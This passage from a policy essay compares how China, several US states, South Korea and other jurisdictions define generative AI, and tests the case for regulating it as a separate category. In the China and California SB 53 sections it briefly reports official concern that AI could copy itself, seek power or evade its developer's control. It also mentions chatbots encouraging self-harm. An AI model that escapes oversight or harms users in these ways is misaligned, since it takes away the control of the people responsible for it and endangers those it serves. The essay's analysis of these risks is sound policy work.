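| Ethics review | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Human-like interaction | No | No | Yes | No |

The 2023 Measures don't cover the feed because it doesn't generate content, but other Chinese rules do. The feed must let users turn off personalization, and a feed with a large audience would very likely need a security assessment because it can influence opinion.

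The image tool needs lawfully sourced training data and both kinds of label. Editing faces also requires separate consent. Whether the tool needs a security assessment depends on its potential influence, so a tool for designing kitchens might not need one.

The company has the most duties for its companion chatbot. It must assess the chatbot's safety before launch and again when the chatbot reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If the company used the same model for a customer-service bot, the companion rules would not apply to that bot, but the rules on generated content would.

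The internal model may be the most capable of the four, but it is subject to the fewest duties. The 2023 Measures don't apply because the company hasn't offered the model to the public. Ethics review requirements might apply. Companies whose AI work may pose ethical risks need an ethics committee. According to 解 and colleagues, outside experts must review three kinds of high-risk work, including highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings, though a coding assistant might not qualify.

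The exemption makes sense if the danger is that the public will see harmful content, since only the engineers see what this model writes. It makes much less sense if the model could break into other computers or escape the company's control.

### Severe risks and binding duties

Chinese officials do take that second kind of danger seriously. In September 2024, the standards committee TC260 published an AI safety framework under the internet regulator's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 version didn't rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of preventing loss of control.

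TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, goes further. It says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human control. It also describes a jump in AI's ability to automate cyberattacks. The committee links the new risks to AI's shift from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". Labels and content filters would do little to stop a model from copying itself to another computer.

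It is less clear how much priority the government gives these risks. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. But an expert in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that, at least before Anthropic released its Mythos model, the government had put the subject on its agenda but hadn't decided what it thought. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organization Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The same issue covers an official white paper on arms control that mentions the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but doesn't address other AI-driven chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber misuse.

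Few binding duties have followed. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), suggested that the 2025 framework, which is not a law, might serve as a technical reference and a foundation for future policy. China also added a clause on AI to its revised Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China found that it created no new binding obligations for developers. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission an outside safety assessment, which leaves the choice to them.

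Ethics review comes closest to a binding duty on severe risk because it applies during research and development, and the criteria for expert review don't depend on whether a system generates content. But it covers ethical risks in general and has no specific test for self-replication or cyberattacks. The regulator's May 2026 guidelines address loss of control in agents more directly.

A broader law could apply to the internal models that the 2023 Measures exempt. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into AI legislation, and three groups of legal scholars have written model laws. In September, Chen called for faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as use.

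## How the United States, South Korea and others define the systems they cover

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, so most of its definitions come from the states. They have passed separate laws on concerns such as fake media, disasters caused by the most advanced models, and automated decisions about jobs and loans. Five state laws show how the definitions differ.

| Law | What brings a system under it | Status in December 2026 |
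|---|---|---|
| California SB 942 | It generates synthetic content | In force since 2 August 2026; widened on 30 September |
| California AB 2013 | It generates synthetic content | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | It is a broad model trained with more than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
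| Colorado SB 26-189 | It influences an important decision about a person | Duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays them |

### California's laws on generated content

The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) defines a generative AI system as AI that "can generate derived synthetic content", such as text, images, video or audio, that emulates "the structure and characteristics of the system's training data". This wording appears in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which amended the act before it took effect.

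The definition covers systems that generate content by emulating their training data, a condition close to the statistical definition of generative AI. A program that fills in letter templates written by people is outside it because it has no training data, even if a fraudster uses it to send false invoices. The training-data condition probably excludes few tools that make convincing fake pictures or voices, because nearly all of them learned from real examples.

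TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative* explains that text generators meet the act's definition of generative AI, but that the act's duties apply only to images, video and audio. A company whose chatbot writes only text therefore has nothing to label under the act, whereas the EU's marking duty includes text. For images, video and audio, the provider must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, where this is feasible and reasonable. It must also offer a free tool that checks whether its own system made a given file.

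At first, the act applied only to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. An amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold with immediate effect on 30 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). User numbers were a weak proxy for this harm, because a fake video from an obscure tool can spread as far as one from a popular tool. Without the threshold, the act covers more of the systems that can cause the harm, but it also covers many small generators that nobody uses to deceive.

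SB 1000 also renamed the free tool from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The new name is more accurate because the tool looks for one provider's disclosures and can't recognize AI content in general.

Some of the act's duties fall on companies that don't generate media. From January 2027, social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for data about a file's origin and show users what they find. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users embed similar data in real recordings. TechInformed notes that people can strip such data from a file, so a missing AI label doesn't prove that a picture is real. Evidence that it came from a camera may help show that it is. The definition of generative AI determines who must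 label synthetic media, but California also regulates other companies that can help people tell real media from fake.

AB 2013 defines generative AI in almost the same words but uses the definition to decide which developers must publish a summary of their training data. The definition suits this purpose less well. A company could train a hiring classifier on résumés copied from the web, which would raise much the same questions about privacy and permission as training a generative system on them, but AB 2013 would not apply because the classifier produces only scores. China's training-data duties for generative services have the same gap.

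### Laws on the largest models

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 defines the models it covers in two steps, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters would reach the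 threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

SB 53 does not use the word "generative". It defines an AI model as a system that infers how to "generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". Here "generate" means only "produce", since a credit score is also an output of this kind.

A very large chess model would fall outside both SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models because it isn't adaptable to many tasks. A model that only returns scores, but for hundreds of purposes, would fail the European Commission's test for general-purpose models. Its status under SB 53 would depend on whether hundreds of kinds of score amount to "generality of output", a phrase the law doesn't define.

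The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines foundation models, frontier models and catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms as California's law, also without using the word "generative". The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two laws differ more in their procedures. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, though both states require them to notify an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, while New York raises it from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

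California and New York put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. China's 2023 Measures exempt a powerful model that only the company's own engineers use. Both states would cover the same model as soon as the developer had started training it with enough compute.

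Three federal proposals from late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, also concern advanced AI, but none is law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may let developers meet SB 53's incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal rules.

### What California counts as catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the way a model contributes to it. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

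- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Content matters most for the weapons item, since a model would usually help by providing instructions, but SB 53 excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The other two items concern what a model does. Under this definition, a system that steals a billion dollars by operating software could create a catastrophic risk even if nobody reads its output, while a chatbot that writes a convincing account of a robbery does not.

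The definition leaves out some serious harms. Fake videos that changed an election result would not qualify unless they also involved one of the listed acts and caused enough deaths, injuries or damage. A credit model that wrongly refused loans to a million people would not qualify either. Losses also have to come from a single incident, so it is unclear how the law would treat a model that stole small amounts from thousands of victims over a year. California has other laws for some of these harms, and a definition meant for rare disasters doesn't need to include all of them.

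The compute and revenue thresholds also leave gaps, as the legislature recognized. It found that foundation models from smaller companies, or ones behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require further legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider much the same factors that favor using a proxy: whether developers can tell before training that a definition will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

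The whistleblower section, which protects certain employees of frontier developers who report dangers, defines catastrophic risk more broadly. The risk can come from any foundation model, including one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Colorado's law on decisions

Colorado passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 and replaced it before its main duties began. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reported that month that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law's start.

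The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, classifications, predictions, recommendations or other output that people use to "make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. People usually contrast almost all of these listed outputs with generative AI. The definition doesn't require machine learning, so a formula an analyst wrote by hand could qualify, although simple spreadsheets that need human analysis are exempt.

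The law's duties apply only when the technology "materially influences" a "consequential decision", meaning one about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for example by ranking or scoring candidates. A lender's credit score qualifies whatever technique produces it, as it does under the EU's high-risk rules. The law explicitly exempts spam filters, calculators and spell-checkers.

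The organization using the technology must tell people about it beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can then ask for help correcting wrong personal data and for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

Colorado's law exempts a program that generates summaries of job applications for a human reviewer if the program produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The law therefore treats scores as risky and summaries as relatively safe, which is a reasonable assumption about most summaries. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could lose that person the job, and officials would have to decide whether the omission counted as an inference.

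Chatbots are also exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. If an employer asks an ordinary chatbot to rank ten applicants anyway, the exemption probably fails because the employer intends to use the ranking. The employer would then have to notify the applicants. The chatbot's developer would still have no duty to supply documentation if it had never offered the product for such decisions.

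These laws would probably apply to four common systems as follows.

| System | SB 942 | SB 53 | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot based on a frontier model | Meets the definition, but has nothing to label | Yes | Only if someone uses it for a consequential decision |
| Narrow public image generator | Yes | No | No |
| Credit score from logistic regression | No | No | Yes |
| Video feed | Only as a large platform, from 2027 | No | No |

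The fewest duties apply to the feed, because it generates nothing, has one task, and makes no decision about anyone's job or loan. Colorado also excludes advertising, search, content moderation and product recommendations from its list of consequential decisions. Other state laws may apply to feeds, particularly those for children, but none of these three definitions was written to address the harm that ranking videos might do.

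### South Korea's categories in one statute

South Korea's Framework Act on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines the three approaches and sets separate duties for each category.

South Korea's Framework Act defines generative AI as systems that produce text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data. This is close to California's definition. The Act requires providers to tell users that a product is based on generative AI and to label its output, with a clearer notice for realistic fakes.

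The high-impact category is based on use and covers AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, hiring and loan screening. Providers must manage the risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, and arrange human oversight. The third category is based on total training compute. Developers of systems above a threshold set by decree must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor safety incidents.

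A system can belong to more than one category. An image generator has only the labeling duties, and a logistic regression that screens loan applicants has only the high-impact duties. A hospital chatbot that helps decide on treatment could have both, and if it ran on a large enough model, the developer would have the safety duties as well. Because the categories are separate, the legislature didn't have to assume that every system that generates content also poses the other two kinds of risk.

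*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, unlike the EU's definition, none of South Korea's four definitions of general-purpose AI or its subtypes refers to the ability to do a variety of tasks. They refer instead to scale, training data, how advanced a system is, and its potential impact. A huge model that only played chess would therefore not be excluded from the compute category just for being narrow, though it might be for other reasons. The study relied partly on AI-assisted translation of Korean texts, with checks, so fine points of wording deserve some caution.

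### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries and territories, including South Korea, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, together with the EU. They call these places "AI middle-powers" because none hosts a developer of frontier models. The sample leaves out the United States and China for the same reason. Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the findings for each place.

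The researchers looked for rules on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They included binding laws, guidance, strategies and proposals, but only if a text defined general-purpose AI or a subtype such as generative AI, or responded to risks specific to such systems. Of the 101 instruments that qualified, 42 contained a definition, and some contained several, for a total of 52 definitions.

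They then compared each definition with six features that they associate with general-purpose AI: large scale, the ability to do a variety of tasks, training on vast amounts of unlabeled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and high potential impact. Eighteen of the 52 definitions include none of these features and instead define generative AI by what it produces. Just over two-thirds of all 52 omit the ability to do a variety of tasks, and the most common feature, training on unlabeled data, appears in only 22.

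Definitions based on output are therefore common, but few of the definitions in the sample have legal force. Only five binding instruments define generative AI: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act and its implementing decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in the courts. The other fifteen binding instruments impose duties without defining it, while nearly half of the non-binding ones include a definition. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan define generative AI purely by its output, and only in non-binding instruments.

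Schwab and colleagues call this a mismatch because governments are most precise where precision matters least. That criticism is fair for laws that put duties on model developers, who need to know whether the law applies to them, but less convincing for bans. A law against using a cloned voice for fraud can name the fraud and the cloned voice without defining generative AI, much as the EU's new bans name the harmful images. In the mapping, prohibitions concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

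It is also often unclear whether a definition covers a model or a system. Half of the 52 definitions describe a model, only four describe a system in the AI Act's sense, and others use "system" when describing properties of a model. Outside the EU, a developer and a company that builds products on its model may both be unsure which of them must comply.

The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for their range and for the languages the team could read, and they warn against generalizing from this sample. They took their six features partly from the AI Act itself, which helps explain why the EU is the only jurisdiction whose definitions cover all six. Counting instruments also gives an end-user guide on chatbots the same weight as a statute.

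The rule for including instruments could have exaggerated the role of generative AI, because a text could qualify just by defining the term. The researchers tested this by removing the twelve instruments that had qualified only for that reason, and their main findings held. The removed instruments were more often non-binding and more often about using generative tools than about building models.

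A different limit matters more for comparing generative AI with other AI. The mapping would have excluded a law on credit scoring or hiring software that neither defined general-purpose AI nor addressed its specific risks. Colorado's law might have been left out for that reason even if Colorado had been eligible. The mapping can therefore show how governments describe generative and general-purpose AI, but not how often they choose to regulate by use instead.

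## The argument for a separate category of generative AI

Some lawmakers and scholars see generative AI as a fundamentally new technology that needs new laws and institutions. Others would rather adapt the rules that already apply to AI in hiring, credit and housing. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, describe both camps. The first camp's argument is easiest to test as five premises:

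1. Officials can reliably identify generative systems.
2. Generative systems cause harms and regulatory problems that other systems do not.
3. Systems that generate no content are less dangerous, or other laws already cover them.
4. Duties written for generated content also fit what generative systems do when they act, for example by operating software.
5. Generation tracks the potential for catastrophe, and no other trigger does better.

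A narrow content law, such as a duty to mark synthetic video, depends on the first premise and a limited form of the second. Officials must be able to recognize generative systems, and those systems must contribute to the harm the legislature wants to prevent. Such a law implies nothing about credit scores or video feeds, so it could still make sense if the last three premises were false.

A general risk law, which uses generation to decide which AI systems need strict oversight of any kind, relies on all five premises. Premise 3 fails if a feed that generates nothing seriously harms its users and no other law applies. Premise 4 has a problem if an agent deletes a company's files, because a label on the agent's text doesn't help. A legislature could drop premise 5 by leaving catastrophes to a separate law like California's SB 53, but its first law would then no longer cover risk in general.

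Both kinds of law need some version of premise 2, which makes one claim about harm and another about the difficulty of regulating.

### Sexual images

The clearest evidence of harm concerns sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reports finding 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,440 (Internet Watch Foundation, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026). The charity counted 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

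The trend is less steady than these comparisons suggest. If 8,029 was a 14 percent rise, the 2024 total was about 7,000, nearly all still images. Assuming the counts use the same definitions, images fell by roughly a third in 2025 while videos multiplied, and images then rose sharply in 2026. The totals also depend on where analysts search and for how long. Even so, thousands of these images and videos exist, and a system that produces no content could not have made them.

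The estimates for Grok are much larger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that the chatbot had made. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65 percent of the sample, which implies a total of about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group didn't examine the prompts, so its estimate includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented ones. If one in a hundred showed a real person who had not consented, that would still be 30,000 images.

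People faked sexual images before generative AI, and some still use older tools. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Those reports include images made with ordinary photo editing. Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, argues that the harms of generative AI are old and that only their scale and speed are new. Barrington's examples include the US Take It Down Act, which treats both authentic and AI-generated intimate images as harmful if the person shown didn't consent.

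Barrington is right that a legislature can prohibit this harm without defining generative AI. But a large enough change in scale can justify a different kind of rule. The police and the platforms can deal with people who edit each picture by hand, but when one product makes millions of pictures in days, it is more practical to require safeguards in the product, as the EU's new ban does.

### Fraud and copyright

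People also use generated content to commit fraud. In March 2025, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke publicly about scammers who used deepfake videos and fake accounts to convince fans that they were in a private relationship with him. One woman nearly divorced her husband and planned to travel across the country to meet the man she believed was Jin, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

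Other frauds use older methods that AI has made faster. After the US fabric chain Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, criminals set up copies of its website and took shoppers' money and card details. Stanford HAI explains that criminals can now clone a real site in minutes, translate it, and publish dozens of variations without writing code. People could already copy websites, so the main change was in the time and skill required.

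Such cases make up a large part of the public record. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies reports of harm involving AI, attributes 57 percent of incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35 percent across the whole dataset. Of the 426 incidents in that category, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The category covers malicious use of any AI, so some of these cases may not involve generated content.

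Scams are often hard to trace to the tool behind them. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. When a scam video spreads on Facebook, journalists name Facebook's owner, Meta, but usually can't identify the program that made the video. This is a reason to require hidden marks that identify the provider, as California and China do, although a criminal can choose a tool that doesn't add them.

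Copyright is a different problem, since the dispute is partly about how companies build a model. Training on protected works can raise a copyright question for any model, including one that only returns scores. Generative models raise a further question because their output may closely resemble a protected work. Wang and colleagues cite lawsuits on both grounds, including the Authors Guild's 2023 suit against OpenAI.

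### What incident counts can show

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. The best known, the AI Incident Database, takes most of its cases from news stories that volunteers submit. Its yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022, and according to Stanford HAI it reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that automatically gathers news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026.

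These totals combine all kinds of AI, but some analysts have broken them down. By mid-2025, the AI Incident Database held 190 deepfake incidents, or 17.2 percent of its total, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). Since the start of 2023, deepfakes had made up almost a third of each year's reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, around half of incidents involve systems built to generate video, voices or images. That figure doesn't seem to include chatbots that write only text, so the share for all generative AI could be higher.

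The Repository uses a language model to classify the incidents, and has so far tested this method only on a small scale. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts and several language models classified the same ten incidents. The experts' agreement with each other on the severity of the harm was only "fair". The pilot covered severity, legal risk level, cause and type of risk, but not the type of system, so it can't confirm the figure of one half, though recognizing a deepfake is probably easier than grading how much harm it did.

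A bigger problem is what the counts measure. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes at least three things. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose a deepfake tool harms 1,000 people and one case in ten reaches the database, while a credit-scoring model harms 10,000 people and one case in a thousand does. The database would contain 100 deepfake incidents and 10 credit incidents, even though the credit model harmed ten times as many people. Growth in the number of recorded incidents is also ambiguous. The count rose 55 percent from 2024 to 2025, but it would have risen 50 percent if people had used AI twice as much and each use had become a quarter less likely to cause harm.

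Mengesha and colleagues describe how a case of AI harm can fail to reach an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was responsible and keep a record. Someone then has to report it, and the report has to reach the database and meet its definition of an incident. A chatbot that says something shocking to an English-speaking user will probably be included. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that probably won't be, because it penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

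The bias doesn't affect all non-generative AI equally. Mengesha and colleagues also list a fatal self-driving car crash among the cases most likely to be reported. This makes one of Booth's comparisons more informative than the overall totals. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AI Incident Database, but incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered those involving all three combined. Journalists readily cover car crashes, so a lack of interest in non-generative AI can't easily explain the whole shift. The shift could still reflect a surge in deepfake use or a fashion for writing about deepfakes. No such comparison is available for credit scores.

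Incidents also vary in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few described broad patterns instead of single events.

Incident counts also depend on how much attention AI gets. According to the OECD, the number of incident reports has risen, but incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that incident data typically reflect how people report more than how often harm occurs. The records are more useful for identifying kinds of harm, which is how *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses them. They document many harms that require generated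 content, which supports the part of premise 2 that a content law needs. But they can't establish that generative AI does more harm than other AI, which a legislature would want to know before making generation the main test of risk.

### Four differences, and which of them depend on generation

The other half of premise 2 is that generative AI is harder to regulate. Wang and colleagues argue this in detail, identifying four differences between generative AI and "predictive" AI, which developers build for one task.

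Their first argument is that generative models have more varied uses than predictive ones. Predictive systems for hiring, lending and choosing tenants all help someone make a decision, so they raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability that one set of rules can address. A generative model might write a children's story, draft a contract or fix a program, and the risks of these uses have little in common. The uses share only technical features of the model, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. Laws that target such features end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

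Generative models are also harder to evaluate. A developer can test a credit score on past loans that were not part of the training data and count how often the score was right. The target is obvious, the range of use is limited, and another tester can repeat the result. A language model has no single task to test, so evaluators use collections of sample questions that may not resemble what people do with it. Companies can also change the model's behavior after testing, through further training or different instructions. Wang and colleagues criticize California's vetoed SB 1047 because developers would have had to judge a model's potential for severe harm before anyone knew how people would use it.

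Generative AI also raises new legal questions, including how to handle copyright, invented statements that damage someone's reputation, cloned voices, and help with making weapons. Each question belongs to a field of law with its own experts, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a single AI statute could replace all of these fields.

Finally, generative AI has a longer supply chain. The developer of a task-specific system usually knows what the customer will do with it. With a general model, one company may train it, another may adapt it, and a third may build it into a product. Courts often limit liability to harms that a company could foresee, and they don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A company that supplies a component is generally liable only if the component is defective or the company takes a substantial role in building it into the product. Applying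 this rule depends on distinguishing the component from the finished product, which may be impossible after another company has retrained the model.

Wang and colleagues changed their terms in the 2026 version, which contrasts "task-specific" with "general-purpose" AI, but much of their argument stayed the same. In the 2025 draft, they warned that it is largely unavoidable for a test of a generative model alone to miss its social context, and they later made the same point about general-purpose AI in almost identical words. They had already defined generative AI in the draft mainly by the lack of a specific training task. They noted there that BERT, an older language model, fits part of this description but doesn't write fluent text.

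To separate the effects of generation from those of generality, it helps to compare a music generator that makes only songs with the hypothetical model that returns scores for hundreds of purposes and never produces content.

| Difference | Song generator | General scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range of uses | No | Yes |
| Hard to evaluate | Partly, since a song has no single right answer | Yes, because testers can't cover every use |
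| New legal questions about content | Yes | No |
| Long supply chain | Not necessarily | Probably |

Only the legal questions about content clearly depend on generation. The range of uses and the supply chain depend on generality, and evaluation depends on both generation and generality. Weapons fit poorly in the table because the danger depends on what information about biology or chemistry a model can provide, and some generative models, such as song generators, can't provide any.

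The generative label might still work in practice because generative models are often general-purpose too, and the European Commission's test is based on that overlap. But if the concern is generality, a law on generative AI would subject the song generator's developer to duties designed for the risks of general-purpose models.

### Rules that name a technology

The choice of label is part of an older debate about technology-neutral and technology-specific law. A technology-neutral law regulates an activity or its consequences, such as publishing an intimate image without consent. A technology-specific law regulates how something works, for example by requiring image generators to have a filter. Wang and colleagues generally prefer the neutral kind. Technical definitions go out of date, and companies can redesign their products to avoid them. A compute threshold can miss a misinformation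 bot that uses little compute while covering a large climate model. They acknowledge that these are strictly problems with rigid rules, like Schauer's restaurant sign, but they expect technology-specific laws to be rigid more often because technical features are easy to state as numbers.

Wang and colleagues' main example is EU law on genetically modified crops. The law targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, in which scientists combine DNA from different sources. Seed companies instead used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with commercially useful traits. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that these crops may carry risks as great as those of the crops the law targeted, or greater.

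A developer could respond to a law on generated content in a similar way. Suppose a company replaced its companion chatbot with a program that picked each reply from ten million prewritten ones. The program would select text instead of generating it, but a lonely user might become just as dependent on it. However, a company that sells new pictures of imaginary people has no obvious way to make them without generating something, so a definition based on output is harder to evade than one based on a single type of neural network.

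Wang and colleagues would allow technical proxies as a last resort, under three conditions. Technology-neutral rules must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of the proxy-based rule must outweigh its harms.

They suggest that filters against fake intimate images may qualify, because a generator causes this harm immediately, cheaply and on a large scale, and the images are difficult to remove afterwards. Another of their examples is facial recognition, which some US state and local governments have banned officials from using. Facial recognition matches faces and generates no content, so the conditions can justify a strict rule for either generative or discriminative AI. A general category for generative AI would be harder to justify under the second condition, since it would include song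 generators and text summarizers that pose no severe risk.

Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, are more willing to name technologies but want narrower categories. Lawmakers don't apply the same rules to children's bicycles and airliners just because both are vehicles. Williams and Winters would make it a crime to create or distribute sexual deepfakes, require developers to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias, and ban chatbots from conducting therapy. Each measure addresses a particular harm from a particular kind of system. Their list of technologies includes generative AI, but that category covers both transcription tools and companion chatbots, which would hardly need the same rules.

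Supporters of technical proxies reply that waiting for evidence of harm can be dangerous. An official can check a model's training compute before anyone uses it, whereas a law about consequences may apply only after the damage is done. Compensation would be little use after a pandemic, for example. Wang and colleagues accept this point and compare such risks to those of nuclear power, where governments control materials and facilities in advance. They recommend that any technical threshold come with a way to revise it.

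Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Howell agrees that generative AI needs a different framework, but argues that this is because nobody can predict its effects well enough for ordinary risk management to work. Howell therefore favors rules for specific uses and ways to compensate people after harm, such as insurance. This could work for a false statement in a legal document, where the client can show a loss and the insurer can pay it. It is much less convincing for a harm that could kill so many people that no insurer could pay the claims.

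Governments that need to act early must still decide where to act. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing the chain of events that leads to a harm and finding out what currently blocks each step. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon, for example, needs an idea, genetic data, materials, a laboratory, and time for testing. A government can screen orders for dangerous materials and license laboratories whether or not the person used AI. If someone could use a model to work out how to make a weapon from ordinary ingredients, those controls would be much less useful, and a rule for the model itself would become more important. Whether that rule applied would need to depend on the model's skill in biology, which an official can't infer from the fact that it generates content.

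## Models that fall on both sides of the line

Any law on generative AI needs the first premise, that officials can reliably identify generative systems. The statistical line places some models clearly, such as naive Bayes, which is generative, and logistic regression, which is not. Others are harder to place, because companies now build classifiers out of text and image generators, and researchers have used a classifier to generate images. Whether this defeats the premise depends largely on whether a law classifies the model or the product.

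### A language model that answers yes or no

A reranker takes the results of a search and sorts them by relevance. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes rerankers built on a general language model. The developer gives the model a query, a document and an instruction, then checks how likely "yes" and "no" are as the next word. *MIPR* (2026), a benchmark for product search, gives the formula:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

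Here z_yes and z_no are the raw scores for the two words. If they are 2 and 0, the relevance score is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. The system ranks the document by that number without generating any text.

A language model calculates a raw score for a word by combining h, a list of numbers that is its internal summary of the text, with w, a list of weights for that word. When the model chooses only between "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" depends only on the difference between their raw scores. That probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = (w_yes − w_no)·h. This is logistic regression, the textbook discriminative method, applied to features from a generative model. *MIPR* describes an implementation that saves memory by calculating scores only for these two words.

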